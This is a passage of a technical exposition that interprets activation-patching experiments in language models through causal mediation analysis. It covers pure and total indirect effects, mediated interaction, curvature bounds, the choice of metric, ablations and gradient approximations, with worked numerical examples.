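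Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the corrupted prompt as the reference and choose the paths that run through the component. The bypass then supplies r', its corrupted contribution, while the component's output changes from h' to h. If Φ(r, h) is the model's output for a given bypass and component, the path-specific effect is

Φ(r', h) − Φ(r', h') = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'),

which is what denoising measures. This part of the proof is correct.

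Now take the clean prompt as the reference and keep the same paths. The bypass supplies r, and the component's output changes from h to h'. The path-specific effect is

Φ(r, h') − Φ(r, h) = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a),

which is the change that noising produces. Noising therefore isolates the same paths through the same component, and the interaction now enters the denoising effect. For the invented head, denoising measures 1, which is the noising effect of 2.5 minus the interaction of 1.5.

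The word "blocked" overstates the original claim. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the result of surgically removing the bypass edges, but their proof holds those edges at their corrupted values. The later layers still receive r', so changing r' can change the PIE even if h and h' stay the same. When a component interacts with its bypass, its effect always depends on how the bypass is set, and the corrupted setting is no more neutral than the clean one.

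In the example that ended the previous section, the outcome is the product of the input and a mediator that copies it. With 0 as the baseline, the pure indirect effect is 0, so anyone who takes the pure effect as the mediator's own contribution must conclude that the mediator contributes nothing. With 1 as the baseline, the pure indirect effect is −1, equal to the total effect, and the total indirect effect is 0. By the same reasoning, the mediator is now responsible for the entire change.

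This objection doesn't affect the algebra in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' result or their finding that the two patches can rank components very differently. But a researcher needs an independent reason to prefer one prompt as the baseline before calling one ranking purer than the other.

### Grounds for choosing a baseline

In medicine, there is often such a reason, because people are untreated unless someone treats them. Nguyen and colleagues use this idea to build intuition for natural effects, picturing the unexposed state as a system's default, in which no information moves. Switching the exposure then sends information along two paths, which the analyst can open one after the other.

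An IOI experiment with the pABC corruption resembles this. A researcher can treat the corrupted sentence as a state without the behaviour and ask what brings the behaviour about. That question is a reasonable basis for choosing the corrupted baseline, but nothing about the network favours it, because GPT-2 small is not in a default state when it reads about Alice, Bob and Charlie. A researcher could just as well start from the working behaviour and ask what it depends on.

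Nguyen and colleagues also recommend changing the direct path first and the mediator second if the question is whether a mediated effect exists in addition to the direct one. They recommend the opposite order if the direct effect is in doubt, and reporting both orders if the aim is only to describe the effects. Most patching experiments resemble the first case, because every component of a transformer has a bypass, and the bypass as a whole usually has a large effect.

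Their recommendation still doesn't select a patch until the researcher has chosen a baseline:

| Baseline | Changed first | Patch that measures the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Bypass | Noising |
| Corrupted | Component | Denoising |
| Clean | Bypass | Denoising |
| Clean | Component | Noising |

The recommendation has another limit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the total effect equals the PDE if there is no mediated effect. The converse does not always hold, because the two are also equal when the component and its bypass can each produce the output alone. The TIE is then zero, even though the component would produce the output without a clean bypass.

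A better reason for choosing a baseline is that the question concerns something already in one of the two conditions. Pearl (2001) discusses sex discrimination in hiring, with qualifications as the mediator, and quotes a US court ruling that the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different sex and everything else had stayed the same. In Pearl's worked version, the baseline is male, and the NDE is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. For a woman who sues after being turned down, the natural baseline is female.

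Suppose a firm hires every man with a degree, half of the women with a degree and nobody without one. Among the applicants, 80% of men and 40% of women have a degree. If the firm treated men as it treats women, its hiring rate for men would fall from 80% to 40%. If it treated women as it treats men, its hiring rate for women would rise from 20% to 40%. The direct effect of sex is 40 points from the male baseline and 20 points from the female one. Both numbers are correct, but they describe different groups of applicants. They differ because discrimination affects only applicants with a degree, and a larger share of the men have one.

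In a network, the equivalent is the change someone intends to make. An engineer who wants to know what disabling a head would do to a working model starts from the clean run, where the pure indirect effect is the noising effect. Someone who wants to insert a single activation to produce the behaviour where it is absent starts from the corrupted run and needs the denoising effect.

Some pairs of prompts have no such starting point. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for interpreting reward models, which score responses to provide the training signal for language models. Its patching experiments use a preferred and a dispreferred response to the same request. For noising, the preferred response is the clean input and the dispreferred one is the corrupted input, and denoising swaps them. Both are ordinary responses, so only their ranking gives them different roles.

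The name swap in IOI is even more symmetrical because either sentence can be the clean one. The metric is the logit of the clean sentence's answer minus the logit of the other name, so exchanging the sentences reverses the metric's sign, which cancels the sign change in the effects. The denoising effect for one assignment of roles therefore exactly equals the noising effect for the other, because both come from the same patched run.

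If a dataset includes every pair of sentences in both roles, INT averages to zero for every head, however strongly the heads interact with their bypasses. Suppose that denoising a head has an effect of 1 and noising it has an effect of 2.5 when the first sentence is the clean one. Making the second sentence the clean one swaps these effects, so both patches have an average effect of 1.75. INT is 1.5 for one assignment and −1.5 for the other, so the two values cancel. To detect the interaction in such a dataset, a researcher has to examine individual pairs, for instance by averaging the absolute value of INT.

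## The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Changing a component and its bypass together can change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The difference is the mediated interaction (INT), which is 1.5 for the invented head.

To get a formula, subtract both pure effects from the total effect:

INT = TE − PDE − PIE

= [Y(a) − Y(a')] − [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')]

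= Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').

Pairing these four terms in two different ways gives the gap between the total and pure versions of each effect:

TIE − PIE = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] = INT

TDE − PDE = [Y(a) − Y(a', M(a))] − [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] = INT.

For the invented head, the differences between the total and pure effects are 2.5 − 1 and 3 − 1.5, both equal to INT. INT measures how much more the component's change matters when the bypass is clean, which is also how much more the bypass's change matters when the component is clean. INT can be negative. If the clean output were 2 instead of 4, INT would be −0.5, and each total effect would be smaller than its pure counterpart.

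### Three-way and four-way decompositions

Rearranging the first line gives the three-way decomposition, TE = PDE + PIE + INT, which for the invented head is 4 = 1.5 + 1 + 1.5. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, introduced it by splitting the TIE, which researchers usually took as the indirect effect, into the PIE and INT. De Stavola (2014), in *Multiple Mediators*, points out that the two older decompositions differ only in where they put INT, which is part of the indirect effect in TIE + PDE and part of the direct effect in TDE + PIE.

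VanderWeele later split the PDE as well, which requires a reference value of the mediator, m*, that is the same for everyone. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, write the resulting four parts in terms of nested outcomes. The numbers below are for the invented head with m* = 0, supposing that setting its output to zero gives a logit difference of 1.8 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one.

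| Part | Formula | Source of the effect | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*) | Neither mediation nor interaction | 1.3 |
| Reference interaction | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') − Y(a, m*) + Y(a', m*) | Interaction only | 0.2 |
| Mediated interaction (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') | Both | 1.5 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | Mediation only | 1 |

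The first two parts add up to the PDE. The reference interaction makes sense for smoking and blood pressure. Some people would have high blood pressure even if they didn't smoke, and it may make smoking more harmful to them. That extra harm comes from an interaction, but it isn't mediated, because smoking didn't cause the high blood pressure.

The choice of m* affects only the first two parts. VanderWeele's general formula for INT contains m*, but Gao, Li and Luo (2020) show in *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* that the terms with m* cancel, leaving the four outputs in the table.

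For a single pair of prompts, M(a') is a known vector, so a researcher can use it as the reference value. The reference interaction then becomes

Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 0,

the controlled direct effect becomes the PDE, and only three parts remain. Among people, M(a') varies from person to person, so no single m* can equal it for everyone. In a network, the researcher can choose a new reference for each pair, which removes the reference interaction from the average too. It generally comes back if all pairs share one reference, such as zero or an average activation.

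### Interaction as curvature

A layer only adds the component's output to the bypass, so any interaction has to come from what the model does with the sum. Suppose the residual stream were a single number z, equal to 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output metric were z². On the clean prompt, the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The metric is 0 with neither change, 1 with the component's change, 4 with the bypass's change and 9 with both, so INT = 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The component's change raises the metric by 1 when z starts at 0 and by 5 when z starts at 2, because z² is steeper at larger z. If the metric were 3z instead, the four values would be 0, 3, 6 and 9, and INT would be 0.

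Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version of this. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and δ_B the change in the bypass's contribution. Let z' be the corrupted run's stream at the point where the component writes to it, and let Ψ(z) be the output metric that the rest of the model computes from a stream z. The four runs are then

Y(a') = Ψ(z')

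Y(a', M(a)) = Ψ(z' + δ_M)

Y(a, M(a')) = Ψ(z' + δ_B)

Y(a) = Ψ(z' + δ_M + δ_B).

The four streams are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. It lies in a space with many dimensions (GPT-2 small's stream has 768 at each token position), but it is still a flat, two-dimensional figure. Any point in it has the form z' + sδ_M + tδ_B, with s and t between 0 and 1. Write g(s, t) for the metric at that point. The proof has four steps:

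1. In terms of the corners, INT = [g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)] − [g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)]. The first bracket is the TIE and the second is the PIE.
2. Each bracket is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1, so it equals the integral over s of the slope ∂g/∂s. The TIE uses the slope along the edge t = 1, and the PIE uses the slope along the edge t = 0.
3. INT is therefore the integral over s of the difference between the two slopes. That difference is how much the slope changes as t goes from 0 to 1, so it is itself an integral, over t, of the mixed second derivative ∂²g/∂t∂s.
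4. By the chain rule, the mixed derivative at each point equals δ_Mᵀ ∇²Ψ δ_B.

The symbol ∇²Ψ stands for the Hessian, a square table of the metric's second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the metric's slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate j increases. Since δ_M and δ_B are the same at every point of the parallelogram, they come out of the integrals, leaving

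INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. In the one-number example, the second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, and the formula gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, as before.

The formula also limits how large INT can be:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖.

The first two factors are the lengths of the two changes, and the third is the strongest curvature in any direction at any point of the parallelogram. INT can be far below this limit because the Hessian may not link the directions in which the component and the bypass change, or because positive curvature in one region cancels negative curvature in another.

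The bound suggests that the two patches will agree better when the prompts are more alike. If both changes become ten times smaller, the bound falls by about a factor of 100, while the pure effects typically fall by only about a factor of ten. INT then becomes small relative to the pure effects.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues varied only the component's change, by moving the patched activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. This fits the formula, but the formula does not guarantee a straight line, because H̄ is an average over a parallelogram that also grows with δ_M.

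### When the interaction is zero

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give two conditions that each make INT exactly zero. One is that the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts. For example, if δ_M is zero, Y(a', M(a)) equals Y(a') and Y(a, M(a')) equals Y(a), so the four terms cancel.

The other condition is that Ψ is additively separable on the parallelogram, meaning that the metric is the sum of one function of s and another of t:

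g(s, t) = f(s) + k(t).

Substituting the four corners gives

[f(1) + k(1)] − [f(1) + k(0)] − [f(0) + k(1)] + [f(0) + k(0)] = 0.

An affine function, which is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates plus a constant, is always separable. A separable function can also be curved. The output r³ + h³ from the previous section is an example if the component and the bypass write to different coordinates, so that the model can cube them separately.

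Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights, often produces separable models. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a variable can therefore produce an interaction only if some operation reads both that variable and another that the corruption changes, for instance to compare two counts. Researchers use compiled models to test circuit-finding methods, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that these tests probably don't reproduce the interactions of real transformers.

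These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The function g(s, t) = s(1 − s)t isn't separable, yet it is zero at all four corners, so INT is zero. Halfway through the component's change, at s = 0.5, switching the bypass raises g from 0 to 0.25. An INT of zero therefore means the two full patches have equal effects on this pair of prompts, but a partial patch could still reveal an interaction.

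### Which operations create curvature

In a transformer, curvature comes from several operations:

- **Query-key products.** An attention head scores each earlier position by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one. If the component changes the query and the bypass changes the key, the score contains the product of the two changes.
- **Softmax.** The head turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so raising one score reduces the weight of every other position.
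- **Weighted sums of values.** The weights then multiply vectors that the head computes from the stream at each position. The component may change the weights while the bypass changes the vectors.
- **GeLU.** This function, which GPT-2 applies inside its MLPs, is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. If a component adds 1 to a neuron's input, the neuron's output barely changes when the bypass has set the input to −5, but rises by about 1 when the bypass has set it to 3.
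- **LayerNorm.** This normalisation step divides the stream by its standard deviation. If the bypass doubles the standard deviation, the same component output counts for half as much.

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm once more after its last layer, so even the final MLP can interact with its bypass, although no heads or MLPs come after it.

Newer models often replace GeLU with SwiGLU and LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which are also curved. Their rotary position embeddings are linear in the queries and keys, so they add no curvature of their own. Vaidvanathan and colleagues check that all these operations are smooth enough for the Hessian formula. A network with ReLU units is not smooth enough because ReLU has a kink at zero, but a researcher could still compute INT from the four outputs.

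### Interaction depends on the output scale

The metric itself can be another source of curvature. Suppose the output is 1 in the corrupted run, 2 with only the component clean, 3 with only the bypass clean, and 6 in the clean run. As differences, these outputs have an interaction of

6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

Their logarithms have none:

log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0.

On the original scale, the PIE is 1 and the TIE is 3. On the log scale, both are log 2, because the component doubles the output whichever value the bypass has. Conversely, outputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have no interaction on the original scale but a negative one on the log scale.

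For a language model, this means that INT depends on whether the researcher measures logits, probabilities or ratios of probabilities. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so an INT of zero on that scale means that the component multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by the same factor whatever the bypass carries. Here is the invented head on three scales:

| Metric | Corrupted run | Only head clean | Only bypass clean | Clean run | INT |
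|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Odds of "Mary" against "John" | 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 54.6 | 48.4 |
| Probability of "Mary", if only the two names are possible | 50% | 73.1% | 81.8% | 98.2% | −6.7 points |

INT is 37.5% of the total effect on the logit difference and about 90% of the total effect on the odds, but it is negative for the probability. Denoising the head changes the probability more than noising it does (23.1 points against 16.4), because the probability is already near its ceiling when the bypass is clean. Depending on the metric, a researcher could conclude from the same four runs that the rest of the model amplifies this head or that it makes the head partly redundant.

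The Hessian explains the change of sign. If a researcher replaces the metric Ψ with some function f(Ψ), the new Hessian is

f'(Ψ) ∇²Ψ + f''(Ψ) ∇Ψ ∇Ψᵀ,

where ∇Ψ is the vector of the metric's slopes. The second term comes entirely from the change of scale. It can create an interaction even if Ψ is affine, as long as the component and the bypass each affect the metric. Only a change of units or a constant shift, for which f'' is zero, avoids it.

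Rankings of components are less sensitive to the choice of metric. For a single pair of prompts, all components share the same two unpatched runs, so an increasing function such as the conversion from logit difference to two-name probability can't change their order by PIE or TIE, though it can change their order by INT. When the researcher averages over many pairs, such a function can change all three rankings.

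The choice between logits and log-probabilities can also affect INT. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. This term cancels when one token's log-probability is subtracted from another's, so the difference has the same INT as the difference between their logits. For a single token the term remains, and because it is a nonlinear function of the logits, the token's log-probability and logit can have different INTs.

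Epidemiologists face the same choice with risks. *Associations of cumulative exposure and dynamic trajectories of the combined atherogenic-frailty index* (2026) examined how a blood-fat index and a frailty index jointly predict having more than one cardiometabolic disease. The additive measure of interaction, which combines relative risks in the same pattern as INT, was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.78). The multiplicative measure, where 1 means no interaction, was 0.95 (0.64 to 1.43), so the data are also compatible with a moderate multiplicative interaction in either direction.

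Calculating shares from ratios can also give wrong answers when there is no additive interaction. In one of the artificial populations that Kaufman and colleagues constructed, the exposure and the intermediate do not interact in any individual, and 32.8% of the effect runs through the intermediate. The usual calculation, which compares the risk ratios with and without adjustment for the intermediate, gives 22.8%.

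Epidemiologists generally consider additive interaction the more important kind for public health, since differences in risk correspond directly to numbers of cases. For explaining a network's computation, the logit difference seems the better metric because it is a linear function of the final normalised residual stream and so adds no nonlinearity. Measuring how often a patch would change the model's sampled answer requires probabilities, including their ceiling effect.

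### Direct, indirect or neither?

Whether INT belongs to the indirect effect depends partly on what "the effect through the mediator" means, and the phrase has two reasonable readings. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a college preparation program that may work partly by increasing students' self-awareness. One way to define the indirect effect is to compare the program with a modified version that cannot influence self-awareness. This gives the TIE, which includes INT. Another is to compare no program with a version that can work only through self-awareness. This gives the PIE, which leaves INT to the direct effect.

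One argument for calling INT indirect is that it disappears if the exposure doesn't change the mediator. This is somewhat persuasive in medicine, where the exposure always changes in the comparison, but the study has to find out whether the mediator does. It is less persuasive for a network, where INT also disappears if the bypass doesn't change. Swapping the two changes in the formula δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B gives the same result, because the Hessian is symmetric.

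Kaufman and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that the indirect effect has no single true value and that the total effect can't be decomposed. In their second artificial population, which allows interaction, the exposure raises the risk by 47 percentage points. They count a person's effect as indirect if holding the intermediate fixed would remove it. The indirect effect is then 16.2 points if experimenters prevent the intermediate in everyone and 3 points if they force it to occur. The values differ because people who need both the exposure and the intermediate to develop the outcome count only when the intermediate is prevented, while people for whom either is enough count only when it is forced.

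The first conclusion still holds after VanderWeele's later work, since the PIE and the TIE differ. The second holds only when the total effect is split into two parts, without a separate term for interaction. Adding INT as a third term gives an exact decomposition of the total effect, although estimating the terms in people still requires strong assumptions.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that INT, which analysts often treat as a nuisance, may reflect a real clinical or biological process. Acid reflux damages the oesophagus, and the damage can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, this damage heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is mediated interaction. High radiation exposure, by contrast, can permanently damage the gonads, which leads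 to infertility even after the exposure has ended, so that effect is purely indirect.

The two-way decompositions cannot distinguish all such cases. The table compares these two idealised diseases with one that the exposure causes directly, counting the total effect as 1 each time:

| | PDE | PIE | INT | PDE + TIE | TDE + PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible damage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
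| Permanent damage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| Direct cause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |

The usual decomposition, PDE + TIE, gives the same result for reversible and permanent damage, although stopping the exposure would help only if the damage is reversible. The alternative, TDE + PIE, distinguishes those two cases but gives the same result for reversible damage and a direct cause. Only the three-way decomposition distinguishes all three cases.

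Ikram and VanderWeele give the example of clownfish, which are all born male, with one male in a group becoming female. If the group of males is the exposure, the female is the mediator and offspring are the outcome, neither the males nor the female can have offspring without the other. Neither has a pure effect, and assigning all the offspring to one or the other would be arbitrary. Splitting INT equally would give 1.75 to the invented head and 2.25 to its bypass, but it would hide whether the two changes reinforce or weaken each other.

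Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow Ikram and VanderWeele and recommend using INT as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. Reporting INT for a network takes no more computation than reporting both patches, since the PDE, the PIE and INT all come from the same four outputs. A reader can reconstruct either two-way decomposition from these three effects. The reader needs to know the output scale, and also the baseline, because reversing the comparison flips the sign of every effect except INT.

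## What denoising and noising patches measure

Denoising a component measures its pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising it measures its total indirect effect (TIE). Subtracting either indirect effect from the total effect (TE) gives the corresponding direct effect.

Denoising compares two runs with a corrupted bypass, Y(a', M(a)) and Y(a'), and their difference is the PIE. Since TE = PIE + TDE, the rest of the total effect is the TDE. Noising compares two runs with a clean bypass, Y(a) and Y(a, M(a')), and their difference is the TIE. Since TE = TIE + PDE, the rest of the total effect is the PDE.

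The table gives the values for the invented head in brackets.

| Patch | Input | Inserted activation | Effect measured | Effect implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Corrupted, a' | Clean, M(a) | PIE (1) | TDE (3) |
| Noising | Clean, a | Corrupted, M(a') | TIE (2.5) | PDE (1.5) |

One patch and the two unpatched runs therefore give one pair of effects but not the other. If denoising the head raises the logit difference from 0 to 1, noising it could still lower the clean output of 4 by any amount, because Y(a, M(a')) comes from a run that the researcher hasn't done. Running both patches gives all four effects and the interaction, INT. Patching every head of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per pair of prompts in one direction and 290 in both.

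Subtracting the TIE from the TE gives the PDE only if the TIE keeps its sign. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a component's contribution in *AtP* as the absolute value of its average noising effect, because they only want to know how much each component matters. If the TE is 4 and the absolute value of the TIE is 2.5, the PDE is 1.5 when noising lowers the output and 6.5 when noising raises it.

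### Normalised scores

Researchers often rescale the patched output so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run. Zhang and Nanda do this for the logit difference:

score = (patched output − Y(a')) / (Y(a) − Y(a')).

For the invented head, the score for a denoising patch is PIE/TE, or 25%. The same formula gives PDE/TE, or 37.5%, for a noising patch, which is the share of the effect that survives the patch. Noising destroys the remaining 62.5%, or TIE/TE. A high score therefore means that the component matters when the patch is denoising, but that it doesn't matter much when the patch is noising.

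A clean head alone produces 25% of the behaviour, and a clean bypass alone produces 37.5%. The remaining 37.5% is INT, which denoising leaves out and noising includes. Neither the denoising result of 25% nor the noising result of 62.5% is therefore the head's share of the behaviour, because a share of 25% would leave 75% for the bypass, which is more than the bypass produces alone, and a share of 62.5% is more than the head produces alone.

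Patching scores also differ from shares of the effect because they don't add up to 100% over all components. Suppose one head only passes on what an earlier head writes, and the whole effect runs through the two of them. Restoring either head restores the whole effect, so each scores 100%. A score can also be negative if the component's clean activation makes the right answer less likely, or above 100% if the rest of the clean run counteracts the component's effect.

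Another choice is whether to average the scores or to divide the average PIE by the average TE. Suppose denoising a head restores 1 out of a total effect of 4 on one pair of prompts, and 0.75 out of a total effect of 1 on another. The average score is 50%, but the ratio of averages is 35%. Averaging scores gives more weight to pairs with a small total effect, and a pair whose total effect is close to zero can dominate the result.

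### Which direction published experiments use

Causal tracing is a denoising method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. They used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"). They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

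Meng and colleagues call this rise the indirect effect, and by their formula it is the PIE. Across 1,000 statements, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The table shows their results for activations at the last token of the subject, with the TDE calculated by subtracting the PIE from the total effect.

| Restored activation | PIE (points) | Implied TDE (points) | PIE/TE |
|---|---|---|---|
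| Residual stream at layer 15 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, at their peak | 6.6 | 12.0 | 35% |
| Attention outputs | 1.6 | 17.0 | 9% |

In the first row the component is the whole residual stream at one token, so its bypass runs only through other tokens.

A footnote in the same paper calls the direct effect "noisy and uninformative", without specifying which direct effect. The TDE could not have told them anything new about which components matter. For a given set of prompts, it is a constant minus the PIE, so it ranks the components in exactly the reverse order. The PDE would have been new information, but it requires a noising run. (The footnote cites earlier work on gender bias by Vig and colleagues, who used both pure effects.)

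The size of the PIE depends on the corruption as well as the component. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of real prompts, replacing the subject with another one instead of adding noise, so denoising started from a different baseline. Across the settings they tried, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

Automated circuit discovery mostly uses noising. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is responsible for some behaviour. *ACDC*, the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), searches for a circuit by working backwards from the output. It replaces the activation that one component passes to another with its corrupted value and compares the new output with the original model's. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, the algorithm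 removes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and tests the ones that feed into it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes a connection's score as the clean output minus the patched output, which is the formula for the TIE applied to that connection.

This score is strictly a TIE only while the rest of the model is clean. Kramár and colleagues describe the basic method of automated circuit discovery as gradually noising more of the model. Once the search has corrupted some connections, later tests run in a partly corrupted model, and their results may match neither the TIE nor the PIE. Kramár and colleagues chose noising for their own work with automated circuit discovery in mind.

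A patching method's name doesn't always show whether it noises or denoises. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, use denoising patches that they call resampling ablations, although Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" as a name for noising. They study how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues insert activations from one question into a run on another, then measure the logit of the first question's right answer. Under this metric the inserted activations are the clean ones, so the patches measure the PIE.

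### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as a test of whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it. In this sense, activations are fully sufficient if the PIE equals the TE, so that the TDE is zero, and fully necessary if the TIE equals the TE, so that the PDE is zero. The invented head is partly sufficient and partly necessary. Neither property implies the other, since components that work only in combination can be necessary without being sufficient, and redundant components can be sufficient without being necessary.

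A component can be sufficient to restore the answer and still be only part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects what the head copied. Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe a sufficient set of components as a cross-section of the circuit.

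The results of both tests also depend on the pair of prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", a component may be sufficient to produce "Germany" only because the corrupted run already supplies everything else, such as the fact that the answer is a country.

The logit difference can also rise without any restoration. The corrupted model usually has a strong preference for the wrong answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can look helpful. In the indirect object task, swapping the names moves the average logit difference from 3.56 to about −3.56, a total effect of about 7.1. A patch that destroyed the model's preference between the names would bring the corrupted output up to 0 and score 50%, although it supplied no information about the right name. The same damage to a clean run would destroy 50% of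 the effect. Looking at the two logits separately helps to detect this. The pABC corruption also helps, because its average logit difference starts near zero, which leaves little wrong preference to destroy.

### Zero and mean ablation

A patch measures a natural effect only if it inserts the activation that the same component has on the paired input. Zero ablation doesn't meet this condition because it overwrites the activation with zeros. Mean ablation doesn't meet it either, because it inserts an average activation, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that no input produces this average.

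In the previous section, setting the invented head's output to zero lowered the clean logit difference from 4 to 1.8. The effect of this ablation is 2.2, while the TIE is 2.5. The two are related by

Y(a) − Y(a, 0) = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a, 0)] = 2.5 − 0.3.

The second bracket compares the corrupted activation with zero, which is unrelated to changing the input. Subtracting 2.2 from TE leaves 1.8, which equals Y(a, 0) − Y(a'). This isn't a direct effect, because both the input and the head's activation change between those two runs.

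The gap can be far larger than 0.3, because ablating a component can ruin the output even if patching it has no effect. Ablation tests whether the model needs the component for anything on this prompt, while patching tests whether the component carries the difference between two prompts.

Mean ablation can give a different effect from the average of many noising patches. Suppose the output is the square of a component's activation, and the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and either 1 or −1, equally often, on the corrupted prompts. Noising always lowers the output from 4 to 1, so the average TIE is 3. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its corrupted average, 0, which lowers the output from 4 to 0, an effect of 4. The two methods are certain to agree only if the output is an affine function of the activation.

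In causal tracing, no sentence has the noisy embeddings, but the model still does a complete run on them, which gives both M(a') and Y(a'). Denoising therefore measures a PIE, as long as the corrupted and patched runs use the same noise. This baseline may not always be useful, though. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still answer correctly, which leaves hardly any total effect to explain.

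The baseline can also be an unrelated prompt. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaces a head's activation with one from a prompt drawn from the model's pretraining data, which measures a TIE relative to that prompt. Computing the PDE as well requires a TE computed with the same prompt, because the decomposition fails if M(a') and Y(a') come from different prompts.

### Gradient approximations

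Patching components one at a time takes a lot of compute in large models. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching avoids these runs by approximating each patch's effect with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a component's activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the same approximation to score every connection in a model.

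The run on which the researcher computes the gradient determines which effect it approximates. Let δ_M = M(a) − M(a'), and let ∇Y(a) and ∇Y(a') be the gradients of the output with respect to the component's activation on the clean and corrupted runs. A first-order expansion around the corrupted run gives

Y(a', M(a)) ≈ Y(a') + δ_Mᵀ∇Y(a'), so PIE ≈ δ_Mᵀ∇Y(a').

Expanding around the clean run, where the patch moves the activation in the opposite direction, gives

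Y(a, M(a')) ≈ Y(a) − δ_Mᵀ∇Y(a), so TIE ≈ δ_Mᵀ∇Y(a).

Kramár and colleagues compute gradients on the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass (which produces the gradients) give them an estimate for every component at once. A second backward pass, on the corrupted run, would also estimate every component's PIE.

The difference between these two estimates is not an estimate of INT, however. In the earlier example with output z², the component adds 1 to a stream that starts at 0, and the bypass adds 2. The gradient is 2z, which is 0 on the corrupted run and 6 on the clean run. The estimates are therefore 0 for the PIE and 6 for the TIE, while the true values are 1 and 5. The estimates differ by 6, but INT is 4. In general, the gap between the estimates is

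δ_Mᵀ H (δ_M + δ_B),

where H is the Hessian averaged along the straight line between the corrupted and clean streams. INT depends only on curvature that links the component's change to the bypass's change, δ_B. The gap also includes curvature along the component's own change, so it can be large even if the component doesn't interact with its bypass at all.

Attention is a common source of such errors. Suppose a head attends to only two positions, and a component raises one position's score relative to the other's from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 8 on the clean prompt. The attention weight on that position rises from 0.5 to 0.9997. If the output equals this weight and nothing else affects it, the PIE and the TIE are both about 0.5. The clean gradient gives an estimate of 0.003 because the weight barely changes with the score near 8. The corrupted gradient gives an estimate of 2. Kramár and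 colleagues found that this kind of saturation made attribution patching miss many important queries and keys. They fix it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

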